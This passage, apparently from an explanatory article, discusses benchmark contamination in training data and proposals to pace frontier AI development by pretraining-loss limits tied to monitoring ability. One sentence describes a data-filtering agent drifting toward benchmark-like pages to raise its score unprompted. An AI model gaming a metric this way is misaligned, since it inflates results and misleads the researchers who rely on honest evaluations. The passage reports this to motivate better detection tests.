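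Checking the prepared data also takes time. If benchmark questions end up in the training text, a model can score well by memorising them. An agent that keeps adjusting a filter to raise a score may favour pages that resemble the benchmark, even if nobody told it to. Researchers need new tests to detect this, and building them requires more data work.

Companies may also decide to develop models only as fast as they can check them. Pachocki has proposed that they agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but objected that a limit on loss would not cover reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning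 if pretraining were restricted, or use the waiting time to find better training methods. Under such an agreement, filtering web pages faster would bring a company to the limit sooner, but it would then have to wait for its safety researchers.
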